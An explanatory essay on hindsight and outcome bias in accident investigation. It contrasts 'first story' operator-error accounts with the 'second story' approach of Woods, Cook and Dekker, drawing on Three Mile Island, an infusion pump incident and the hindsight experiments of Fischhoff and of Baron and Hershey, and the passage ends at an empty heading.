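# Hindsight bias in accident investigation and the "second story" approach

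## Accident investigation, hindsight and the two stories of an accident

Accident investigation examines how a particular accident happened, usually to prevent others like it. Investigators nearly always begin by knowing the outcome, such as a plane crash or a patient's death, and which of the many earlier readings and remarks turned out to matter. This knowledge distorts judgment through what psychologists call hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome tend to judge it more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. Warning signs then seem obvious, which makes the people who missed them seem careless.

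Safety researchers including David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker argue that investigators should work out what the people involved in an accident knew, noticed and wanted at the time. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998) distinguishes two accounts of an accident. The first story is a quick account that ends with a person's error. The second story explains how the work, tools, goals and pressures made that person's action seem reasonable. Much of the research behind the distinction followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which can be told either way.

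### Three Mile Island as operator error

In the plant's Unit 2, pumps pushed water through the hot reactor core, and high pressure kept that water from boiling. A tank of water and steam called the pressurizer held the pressure steady. Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a separate set of pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which take heat from the reactor's water. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. Eight seconds into the incident, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear chain reaction, though radioactive decay kept producing heat. The reactor had responded normally up to this point, but the relief valve stuck open when it should have closed five seconds later.

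The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) calculated that about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. Emergency pumps designed for such a leak started automatically two minutes into the accident and added about 1,000 gallons a minute. Within a few minutes, the operators shut down one pump and throttled the other, which cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They then began draining water from the system.

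There were signs that they had this backwards. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve indicated an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the reactor's containment building. Pressure in the reactor system was also low. Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water, and the operators turned them off. By the time someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, the top of the core was above the water. The Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. The accident did very little harm to anyone's physical health, but the Commission put its cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

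In this account, the accident has an obvious cause. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open. Other investigators had already concluded that the fundamental cause was "operator error".

### The same morning from inside the control room

The panel light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, not the valve's actual position. The operators believed the valve was shut, and on that assumption most of what followed had a harmless explanation.

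The operators also had no gauge for the water over the core. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. Operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) describes the rule in lay terms as a high enough level there meaning enough water. Between five and six minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began turning to steam, and the steam bubbles pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

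A rising level also meant that the system might "go solid", or fill completely with water, which the crew had been trained never to allow. Without a cushion of steam, the pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may be damaged. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the emergency flow, testified that the rapid rise had led him to believe the pumps were putting in too much water.

The hot drain pipe was what researchers in this field call a cue, information that someone in the situation could have used to work out what was happening. It was a weak cue. The operators testified that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. Zewe also knew that the relief valve had opened once that morning and expected the pipe to take time to cool. Many other cues arrived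 at once. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, the crew could not silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust told the investigators. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. For the first eight minutes the crew also faced a second fault, a pair of closed valves that kept backup water from the steam generators, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have revealed it.

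The principle of local rationality, which generalizes from cases like this one, is that people's actions usually make sense given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time. Investigators can use it to decide where to look, but it does not prove that any particular action was reasonable. The operators' testimony is not conclusive by itself either, because they gave it after they knew the outcome and had good reason to want their choices to sound sensible.

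Better evidence comes from the Davis-Besse reactor, built by the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they trusted the level. Two crews made the same misreading within 18 months, which is hard to blame on carelessness by the second crew, at Three Mile Island. Those operators held NRC licenses, and candidates from their training program scored above the national average on the licensing tests. The President's Commission found that the program met the NRC's standard but still left them unprepared.

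Davis-Besse also shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. Outcome bias means judging the same decision, made with the same information, differently depending on how it turned out. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at 9 percent power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. Thinking worse of the Three Mile Island operators than of those at Davis-Besse only because the Three Mile Island core melted is outcome bias. Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable an event was, as when someone reading about the sump alarm today is convinced that a stuck valve was the natural thing to suspect. Writers on safety often fail to distinguish the two. Cook and Woods, for example, illustrate hindsight bias with experiments in which two groups read the same story with different endings and then rate the characters' performance, which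 strictly speaking tests outcome bias.

The second story also includes people outside the control room. Cook and Woods use "sharp end" for the people who directly do a system's hazardous work, and "blunt end" for those who shape that work from a distance through design, management or regulation. At Three Mile Island, the four men on shift were the sharp end, and the blunt end included the utility, Metropolitan Edison, as well as Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had studied the Davis-Besse incident urged that operators receive clear instructions not to turn off emergency cooling. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately noticed the same problem. According to the President's Commission, none of these warnings reached the utilities.

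Hindsight also distorts how people see the blunt end. A memo that predicted the accident stands out once the accident has happened, but a fair judgment of the managers who didn't act on it would need to consider what else they were dealing with at the time. The President's Commission mostly told the second story, but its members sometimes lapsed into hindsight. They wrote that the falling pressure and steady temperature "should have clearly alerted the operators" to a leak. They also called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable", a judgment that is easy to make afterwards. That second claim had some support from before the accident, since a 1974 study of reactor safety had put the probability of such accidents high enough that, by the Commission's reckoning, one was due within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

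### What an investigation produces, and what it leaves open

A full investigation normally produces a timeline, findings, a statement of causes and recommendations, each involving more judgment than the one before.

The timeline is the most factual part, but it still depends on what evidence happens to survive. At Three Mile Island, investigators had data from a recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had fitted temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. They also took more than 150 formal depositions. Still, nobody could establish why the two valves on the backup water lines were closed, and Frederick gave two accounts of why someone finally shut off the leak. In one, a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, and in the other, the crew could think of nothing else to try.

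Findings state what the evidence supports, for instance that the control room was poorly designed for managing an accident. Causes are the findings that investigators judge to have brought the accident about or made it worse. To identify them, investigators rely on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if events had gone differently. The core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps on, if the relief valve had closed, or if the crew had recognized the leak and shut the backup valve. The accident might never have begun if Metropolitan Edison had dealt with a water leak in the plant's valve controls, which had occurred at least twice before. All of these statements can be true together, so which one an investigator calls "the cause" depends on what the investigator wants to explain or change. None of them explains why the people involved acted as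 they did, and critics of "human error" base much of their case on this gap.

The Commission's own choice was mixed. It agreed that the statement about the pumps was true but added that it did "not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident". It still called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but said that poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room, and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents had contributed to that action. Its recommendations followed from these contributing factors and were aimed mainly at the NRC and the industry.

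Explaining an action means showing what led to it, but holding someone responsible for it, legally or morally, also requires a standard that covers what duty the person had, what anyone could fairly expect of them, and whether the circumstances excuse them. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, separated explanation from responsibility in a supplementary statement. He said bluntly that the accident would have been minor without the human errors, and that the safety equipment had worked. Yet he placed primary responsibility for nuclear safety on the utility, shared to a large extent with the equipment suppliers and the engineering firms that designed the plant, and said the same applied to responsibility for the accident.

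Explaining why people made an error can conflict with judging whether they are to blame. ValuJet Flight 592 crashed near Miami in 1996, killing all 110 people aboard, after oxygen generators caught fire in its cargo hold. Workers for a maintenance contractor had shipped the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors brought charges. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker points out that no caps were available in Miami and that the work card required mechanics to tell "expired" canisters from "expended" ones. Those facts largely explain the omission. But a timeline of events can't settle whether the mechanics should have refused the job or raised the alarm, so a court would still have to decide that.

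A document's purpose also affects which facts its writers collect. After a Florida surgeon amputated the wrong leg, a hearing officer wrote the official account, which set out the legal grounds for revoking the surgeon's license. Cook and Woods note that medicine typically has no independent investigators like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines US aviation accidents. An officer in a license hearing has little reason to ask how the hospital's other safeguards against operating on the wrong side all failed on the same day.

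Dekker goes further and argues that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive, because frightened people stop reporting trouble. This claim about how people in organizations behave does not follow from the difference between explaining an action and excusing it, so it needs its own evidence.

### Where the approach came from

The idea is older than Three Mile Island. In 1947, the American psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published a study of what the air force had been recording as pilot errors. As Dekker recounts it, they found that pilots confused the flap and landing gear handles because the two looked and felt alike and sat side by side. Pilots also mixed up the throttle, mixture and propeller controls, whose positions varied between types of aircraft. These mistakes resulted from the design of the cockpit, so designers could prevent them by changing it.

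The second story approach also draws on the social scientist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Simon argued that people decide with limited information, time and capacity to calculate, so they look for an option that is good enough and seldom for the best one. Dekker traces the principle of local rationality to Simon and to a 1994 book by Woods and colleagues. The principle applies Simon's general point to one person at one moment, with a particular set of dials in view.

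These ideas grew into a field of research after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (Woods and Cook, 1999) describes how that accident, the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and several air crashes led psychologists, engineers and organizational researchers to begin long studies of how people contribute to both accidents and safety. Woods worked on human performance at Ohio State University. Cook was a physician in the anesthesia department of the University of Chicago, where he also directed a laboratory on cognition and technology. In December 1997 they brought about 20 safety researchers together with a similar number of health care leaders. They thought health care was at the stage nuclear power had reached at the end of 1979. *A Tale of Two Stories* came out of that meeting.

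Dekker, who taught human factors in aviation at Linköping and then at Lund in Sweden, applied the argument to flying and brought it to a wider readership as the "new view" of human error. In Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen's (2007) version, the investigator tries to understand why people's actions made sense to them, because the same actions may make sense to other practitioners. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer had feared after Davis-Besse that other operators would act as the operators there had.

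## Why "they should have noticed" explains little: the argument of Woods, Cook and Dekker

Woods, Cook and Dekker argue that saying operators "should have noticed" a problem explains very little, even when it is true. For example, anyone who knows about the stuck valve at Three Mile Island can see that the hot drain pipe, the sump alarm and the falling pressure all pointed to it, and will naturally say the operators should have noticed. The argument has five steps.

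1. Knowing the outcome picks out the cues that mattered. Someone who knows that the valve was open can find a few telling readings among more than 100 alarms, while the crew had to search without knowing what they were looking for.
2. Knowing the outcome also turns a branching situation into a line. At each moment the operators faced several possible explanations and several possible actions, each with its own risks. Afterwards only the path to the damaged core stays in view.
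3. Saying what people failed to do does not explain what they did. "They did not close the backup valve" describes something that had not happened, and leaves out why the crew were throttling pumps and draining water instead.
4. By the principle of local rationality, people usually had reasons for what they did.
5. An investigator who finds an error has therefore found something to explain, and should begin the inquiry there.

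Experiments can test the claims about outcome knowledge, which are psychological. The claim about omissions is a point of logic, so it would hold even if hindsight bias turned out to be small or an investigator had none. Even a complete and fair list of what the crew didn't do would leave out everything they did, so "they failed to notice" would still not explain the failure.

Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, a guide for practitioners, gives an example of how an account written in hindsight can leave out the time people need to decide. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 lost power in both engines soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport, and its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River. Pilots in later simulations flew back to LaGuardia, but they already knew what was wrong and turned at once. When the simulation included a realistic 35-second delay for making the decision, the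 plane crashed.

Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, use a case from 1796 to show what is lost by stopping at the error. The astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the problem and found that observers in general differed widely. The method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope. Firing Kinnebrook did not make this easier, and astronomers made progress by changing the instruments and the task.

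### Seven famous medical cases

Cook and Woods begin *A Tale of Two Stories* with seven widely publicized medical accidents. These include the Florida surgeon's amputation of the wrong leg, two chemotherapy overdoses, a mix-up between epinephrine and a local anesthetic, and the death of Libby Zion, which people came to associate with both a drug interaction and tired, poorly supervised young doctors. The other two became criminal matters after a doctor in New York misidentified an injection port and nurses in Colorado gave a drug by the wrong route.

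In the short, simple story of each case, blame fell on whoever was closest to the harm and could have acted differently. The hospital then usually wrote new rules, such as extra checks on the particular drug involved. Cook and Woods object that this misses the general hazard. Some overdoses happen because a drug's effective dose is close to its toxic dose, as it is for many drugs besides the one in the news. Likewise, any surgeon can operate on the wrong side, because human bodies are symmetrical. Regulators revoked the Florida surgeon's license to "send a message", which would help only if surgeons could prevent such mistakes by taking more care.

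Cook and Woods could not say why the Florida hospital's safeguards had failed. Their material on the famous cases came mostly from newspapers, and the researchers at their workshop found these accounts more uninformative than wrong. The report therefore turns to three less famous problems that researchers had already studied: injuries during gallbladder surgery, errors in matching blood for transfusion, and the accidental flow of drugs into patients. Its readers never see one accident told fully in both ways, and some of the contrast between the first and second stories comes from the difference between journalism and months of research.

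### A drug pump that showed no flow

The unintended drug doses came from a computerized infusion device, which controls how fast a drug drips into a patient's vein. In heart surgery, anesthesiologists use several of these devices side by side to give fast-acting drugs that change blood pressure or heart rate. Cook and other researchers were already studying anesthesia at the hospital when one of them heard informally about an incident, and they interviewed the participants within hours.

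During the operation, the patient's blood pressure was rising, so the anesthetist started a device that the team had set up earlier to infuse a drug that would lower it. An alarm sounded and the screen showed no flow. An anesthesiologist saw that the valves between the devices and the patient were closed, and opened them all. By then the pressure had come down by itself, so nobody restarted the device. The team believed the infusion had never begun.

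The patient's blood pressure then kept falling, to an unacceptable level. The anesthesiologist injected other drugs to raise it, but the problem continued. The team looked over the row of devices and saw that the one they had tried to use was not running. They pressed its OFF button anyway. They noticed only later, while preparing another drug, that the bag of pressure-lowering medicine, which had been full, was empty.

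The team had assembled the device wrongly, so the drug flowed freely once the closed valves were opened. Nothing on the device then showed that the drug was flowing. Its sensor covered the chamber where a user could have watched the drops, and the foil that protected the drug from light hid the bag. The OFF button cut the power but did not stop the flow.

The team had a display and an alarm that both indicated no flow, a patient whose pressure can change for many reasons during heart surgery, and a device they had switched off. Someone who already knows what happened can easily say that the team should have checked the bag.

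At first the manufacturer and the senior doctors blamed the user. "You can't make devices completely idiotproof" was a typical comment, and other practitioners felt their own skill and vigilance would protect them. A week later the same kind of device delivered a drug while its screen was blank, and this time one of the senior practitioners was using it. The researchers took the device away in its failed state. They changed the setup of a second device until it behaved the same way, with a video recorder running and the manufacturer's representative present.

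The researchers also watched ordinary operations and saw people misassemble the devices without harm, because the other conditions for an accident were missing. Some users had invented their own precautions. One ran all the devices into a garbage pail for several minutes before the patient arrived, to see whether any alarms went off. Two more incidents occurred during the nearly nine months of research. The researchers then designed a new interface with a visible control that actually stopped the flow.

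Nobody would have learned any of this from the official reports. The manufacturer told the US Food and Drug Administration that the device had worked as designed, and implied that the user had behaved erratically. Other reports in the government's system contained little more than a user's account of a problem that nobody could reproduce.

The team did assemble the device wrongly, and the second story doesn't change that. It explains well why they couldn't discover the error, but less fully why they made it, beyond the fact that several setup steps were easy to omit or get wrong. Cook and Woods were also reporting on their own research. But the incidents had no lasting effect on any patient, so the participants had less to defend than the operators at Three Mile Island, and the researchers could check the participants' accounts against the device.

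### Many causes and no root cause

*How Complex Systems Fail* condenses Cook's general lessons into 18 short points. Hazardous systems have many layers of defense, so one failure is rarely enough to cause a disaster. An accident needs several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. The first infusion incident required both the faulty assembly and the opening of the valves, and the silent display and hidden bag prolonged it. Cook concludes that it is "fundamentally wrong" to name a single root cause, and that people do so out of a social need to blame something specific.

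If every accident has several necessary contributors, statistics that attribute accidents to human failure show only how often a human action was among those contributors. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) report in *State of science*, a review of research on human error, that writers on safety commonly attribute between 50 and 90 percent of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. The US road safety agency assigns 94 percent of crashes to the driver. Investigators might find that road or vehicle design contributed just as often if they looked for it as persistently.

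Cook's other main point is that people at the sharp end always have to both produce something, such as finished operations or electricity, and prevent accidents. Outsiders notice the production when things go well and the prevention after something goes wrong. Managers often leave it unclear how much risk is acceptable for the sake of output, so the person doing the work has to decide by acting. Cook calls every such action a gamble, including those that succeed.

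*A Tale of Two Stories* describes such a gamble in its account of research on gallbladder surgery. Surgeons had begun to remove gallbladders through small incisions while watching a video image. Patients had less pain and recovered faster, but more of them suffered bile duct injuries, some bad enough to lead to a liver transplant. A surgeon who can't see the anatomy clearly can switch to open surgery, which is safer for the duct but gives up the advantages of the newer method. Cynthia Dominguez and colleagues showed 20 surgeons and trainees a video of a difficult operation and asked them, as it went on, how comfortable they were continuing. Their answers showed a hard tradeoff that developed gradually, with no single moment of decision.

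Hindsight can distort how people judge that tradeoff in either direction. Continuing looks reckless if the surgeon cuts the duct, and switching looks timid if the duct turns out to have been in no danger. But a surgeon who handles the risk well will sometimes make a switch that turns out to have been unnecessary. Cook and Woods note that the reactions of colleagues and administrators influence what the surgeon does next time.

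Cook offers hardly any data for his points, and one of them fits the known cases badly. He writes that an identical accident is already extremely unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing, so remedies aimed at the last steps before an accident do little good. Yet the infusion device failed again within a week, and the crew at Three Mile Island repeated the misreading from Davis-Besse within 18 months. The repeats were not identical to the first events, but they were similar enough to make a specific remedy worthwhile, such as an OFF button that stops the flow.

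### The old view and the new view

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) had already set out much of this in a list of 14 premises. One is that an error is a symptom, not a cause. Another is that process and outcome are only loosely connected, so good decisions sometimes end badly and poor ones often do no harm. A third is that the same factors produce both expertise and error. For example, relying on a familiar gauge lets an operator work quickly and well, but leads to error when the gauge gives a misleading reading. The second edition expanded the list to 15 and put first the claim that "human error" is a label people attach after the fact.

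Dekker's *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* turned these ideas into a contrast between two views. In the old view, engineers have made the system basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to it, so safety improves through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline. In the new view, systems are not safe in themselves, because they contain conflicting goals that people must reconcile in their daily work. An error, in this view, is a sign of trouble deeper in the system.

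The contrast is easy to teach, but it is less clear who holds the old view. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins raises this question in defending James Reason, the British psychologist known for the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several layers of defense line up. In 2002 Dekker cited Reason as a source of the new view, but by 2015 he was treating Reason's model as a prime example of the old one. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) shows that the later reading is wrong, since the model traces errors to local working conditions and then to the organization.

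Le Coze (2022) reviews the dispute in *The 'new view' of human error*. He traces the ideas to Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and Woods in the 1980s and 1990s, and finds that Dekker's case against Reason was more radical than theirs. He also finds the term "new view" ambiguous. It covers three programs by different thinkers, which he calls methodological, formal and critical, and Dekker himself has held three versions of it. Some critics, such as Cooper (2020) in *The Emperor has no clothes*, group several schools together as a single target, "New-View". Le Coze's distinctions are useful because an investigator can ask what people knew and wanted without accepting Dekker's attack on Reason.

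Hopkins also objects to the method itself. He agrees that hindsight can corrupt decisions about blame, especially in court, but he calls it a virtue when the aim is prevention, because it reveals things the participants could not see. Investigators look for counterfactual causes, which Hopkins calls "but-for" causes. There are infinitely many of these, since an injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed home that day, so investigators should choose the ones that somebody can control.

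Hopkins is right that nobody could investigate an accident without hindsight. The researchers looked closely at the infusion device only because they knew the drug had escaped. But prevention also depends on judging correctly how visible the danger was. An investigator who thinks the Three Mile Island crew had an obvious leak in front of them will recommend more vigilance, while one who sees how the pressurizer level misled them will recommend an instrument that measures the water over the core. A biased estimate of what people could have noticed therefore leads to the wrong remedy, even if no one is looking for a culprit.

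### Can "it made sense to them" be false?

A passage quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report* states a strong form of the principle of local rationality. It holds that what people do makes sense to them at the time, because "it has to, otherwise they would not do it". If that is true by definition, we learn nothing from it about any particular accident, because an investigator could invent beliefs and goals that would make anything an operator did reasonable.

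Local rationality, the idea that what people do makes sense to them at the time, is false as a claim about every action. Read and colleagues describe how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied crash landings of the B-17 bomber in 1942 and found the same confusion of flap and landing gear controls that Fitts and Jones later reported. The mistake made no sense to the pilots, and people who make such slips are often as puzzled by them as psychologists are. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and errors of this kind virtually disappeared. An investigator can find the causes of such slips, but those causes are not reasons the person had for acting. Local rationality applies to what people intend to do, but often not to what they physically do.

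Defenders of the principle are better off treating it only as a guide to where to look. Woods and Cook say that behavior can be "rational" in this local sense and still be erroneous. That general statement is hard to refute, but an account of a specific accident built on it can easily be wrong. The account of the infusion incident would have failed if the device had displayed the runaway flow on the test bench, or if someone on the team had remembered watching the bag empty.

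The approach can also yield predictions, which a theory that could accommodate any result would not. Woods and Cook admit that researchers are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many, but say they can often predict what kind will occur. In the blood-matching research, Philip Smith and colleagues worked out in advance which test patterns were likely to mislead laboratory technicians, such as those in which several antibodies masked one another. On some cases of this type, practicing technicians gave the wrong answer nearly half the time.

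The researchers on the infusion device also predicted trouble when staff wheeled patients to intensive care, because the device counted falling drops and sideways movement could throw off the count. It is less clear whether this prediction was right. They later heard of a patient who had become unstable on that trip with one of the devices attached. Cook and Woods list the event in a table as one to which the device contributed, but they write in the text that nobody could reconstruct what it had done. The text is safer to rely on. If an investigator has no evidence of what someone saw or believed, saying that "it made sense to them" is only a guess, even if it is a sympathetic one.

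### Managers and designers had reasons too

If the operators' actions made sense to them, the actions of the managers and designers who gave them poor tools presumably made sense to those people too. *Behind Human Error* raises this problem in a parable at the front of the book. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" attribute the failure to the managers and designers, who protest that they followed the rules of their profession, had budgets and deadlines, and could not have known the consequences. A small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they don't know what to say.

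The consistent reply is to treat everyone the same way. Cook does this when he rejects as naive most arguments that managers should have recognized a system's flaws before an accident. Complex systems always have flaws, and most of them never lead to an accident. The faults of the infusion device, for example, became apparent only under the conditions of heart surgery, so a designer testing a single unit could have missed them. The manufacturer's response after the incidents is harder to defend, because by then it had evidence to investigate.

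Investigators still have good reason to look further up the chain of causes. A designer who changes the OFF button protects every patient treated with the device, while a warning to one anesthesiologist may protect very few. This reason concerns where a change would do the most good, not who is guilty. Hopkins's advice to choose causes that someone can control supports the same conclusion.

The managers in the parable also ask how anyone knows that the proposed fixes "will be worth the fortunes required", and the enlightened people hesitate over that too. This question is harder to answer, because a second story lists conditions that contributed to one accident but cannot show how often the same conditions exist without causing harm, or what else the money could buy. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who attributes a disaster to the organization is claiming the right to redesign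 hundreds of people's jobs, and they doubt that anyone doing this work is disinterested.

### Does it excuse carelessness?

Some people do cut corners, and a method that always finds a sympathetic explanation could hide this. To avoid that, the investigator has to find out what a person intended, not assume that it was good. Psych Safety presents local rationality as a claim about perspective, which leaves open whether the decision was correct. Someone who skipped a check to leave early also had a goal that made sense to them, and an honest second story would include it. How to hold that person accountable is a separate question.

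The approach rests on the presumption that most people come to work meaning to do a good job. The infusion case supports this to some extent. Colleagues blamed the first incident on the user and trusted their own vigilance, until a senior practitioner had the same sort of trouble a week later. Carelessness is a poor explanation when several competent people run into the same problem.

Repeated trouble around one person would instead suggest a problem with that person. In a note to their list of famous cases, Cook and Woods mention reports that the surgeon in the wrong-leg case was later involved in a wrong-patient case. They acknowledge that this invites a first story about the individual, but they also see "glimmers" of a second story. They may be right, since two events are not many and a surgeon can encounter the same weak safeguards twice. To find out, an investigator would have to compare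 the surgeon's record with those of colleagues who did similar operations under similar conditions.

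## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgment

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment, mostly by giving them the same account with different endings.

### The Gurkha war with four endings

The best-known experiments come from the doctoral work of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* appeared in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it in 2003. In the first experiment, Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of the facts favored the British and others favored the Gurkhas. For example, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in mountains that suited them.

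The students then gave a probability to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the groups read something false.

English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21.3 percent among those who read no ending and 38.4 percent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than those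 who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. But only 2.1 percent of those who read an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking group, the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" was rated 4.28 on average by students who read no ending, 5.78 by those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 by those who believed the Gurkhas had won. This supports the first step in Woods, Cook and Dekker's argument, that knowing the outcome makes some cues stand out as the ones that mattered. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event.

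The first experiment had not asked students to ignore the ending, and they might reasonably have learned something from it. Fischhoff therefore gave endings to 80 more students and asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had, and their ratings were higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. For the Gurkha war story, however, the average difference was only about one point, and two of the four comparisons went the other way. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance.

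His third experiment is the closest to an investigator's task. He asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who had read an ending guessed that the others had given it a probability 8.7 points higher than students who had not read one guessed. Those who knew the ending expected people who didn't know it to have judged its likelihood nearly as they did themselves.

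### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, divides the bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgment as closer to what happened than it was. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated memory distortion using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

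Each part of hindsight bias can affect an accident investigation differently. Memory distortion is a problem with witnesses, because an operator who now knows about a leak may sincerely recall having suspected one. A belief that the accident was inevitable can affect how investigators state its causes. Foreseeability, as Roese and Vohs define it, concerns a person's belief about their own ability to predict the outcome, but an investigator who feels "I would have known" can easily conclude "they should have known".

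The people involved in an accident and the people judging it may also be biased in opposite directions. Some studies find less hindsight bias after a bad outcome and others find more. Roese and Vohs suggest that the difference depends partly on whether people had control over the outcome. Those who did can protect their self-esteem by saying that nobody could have seen the failure coming, while bystanders can flatter themselves by thinking they knew it would happen. If so, an investigator cannot correct for hindsight just by accepting the operators' view of what was foreseeable.

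Explaining an event can make hindsight bias worse. A surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find a coherent explanation for it, and better explanations increase it more. Merely imagining a different result tends to reduce the bias, but a counterfactual that offers a satisfying cause for the outcome, such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won", tends to increase it. Investigators produce such explanations and counterfactuals as part of their work. A good second story is also a coherent explanation, so it could make an accident seem more inevitable while making the operators seem less to blame.

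Hindsight bias is better established than its division into three parts. Roese and Vohs cite one set of experiments that separated the parts, and they call the evidence for the division sparse.

### The same decision with a good or bad result

Hindsight bias could lead to unfair blame indirectly, because someone who comes to think that a death was likely all along will think worse of the decision that led to it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds to test whether the result also affects judgment directly.

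In one experiment, twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind several decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating of this decision was 0.85 when the man survived and -0.05 when he died. Across all seven such pairs of cases with different outcomes, the average gap was 0.70.

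Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap between the ratings smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

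A doctor might know things that a written case leaves out, so a patient's death could suggest that the doctor missed something. Baron and Hershey ruled out this explanation with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. The result of a fair spin gives no information about whether the choice was a good one, so this difference can only be bias.

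Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case in a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each of their 692 online participants saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the choice himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Even when the man died, participants on average considered the decision more right than wrong.

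Most participants in the replication thought the outcome should count, with an average rating of more than 4 on a five-point scale. This complicates the idea that people know outcomes are irrelevant but can't ignore them. The 44 participants who said the outcome should not count also showed the bias, though with so few people its size is uncertain. Someone training investigators would therefore have to persuade many of them that a good decision can end badly before teaching them to judge decisions apart from their outcomes.

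### Medical reviewers and jurors

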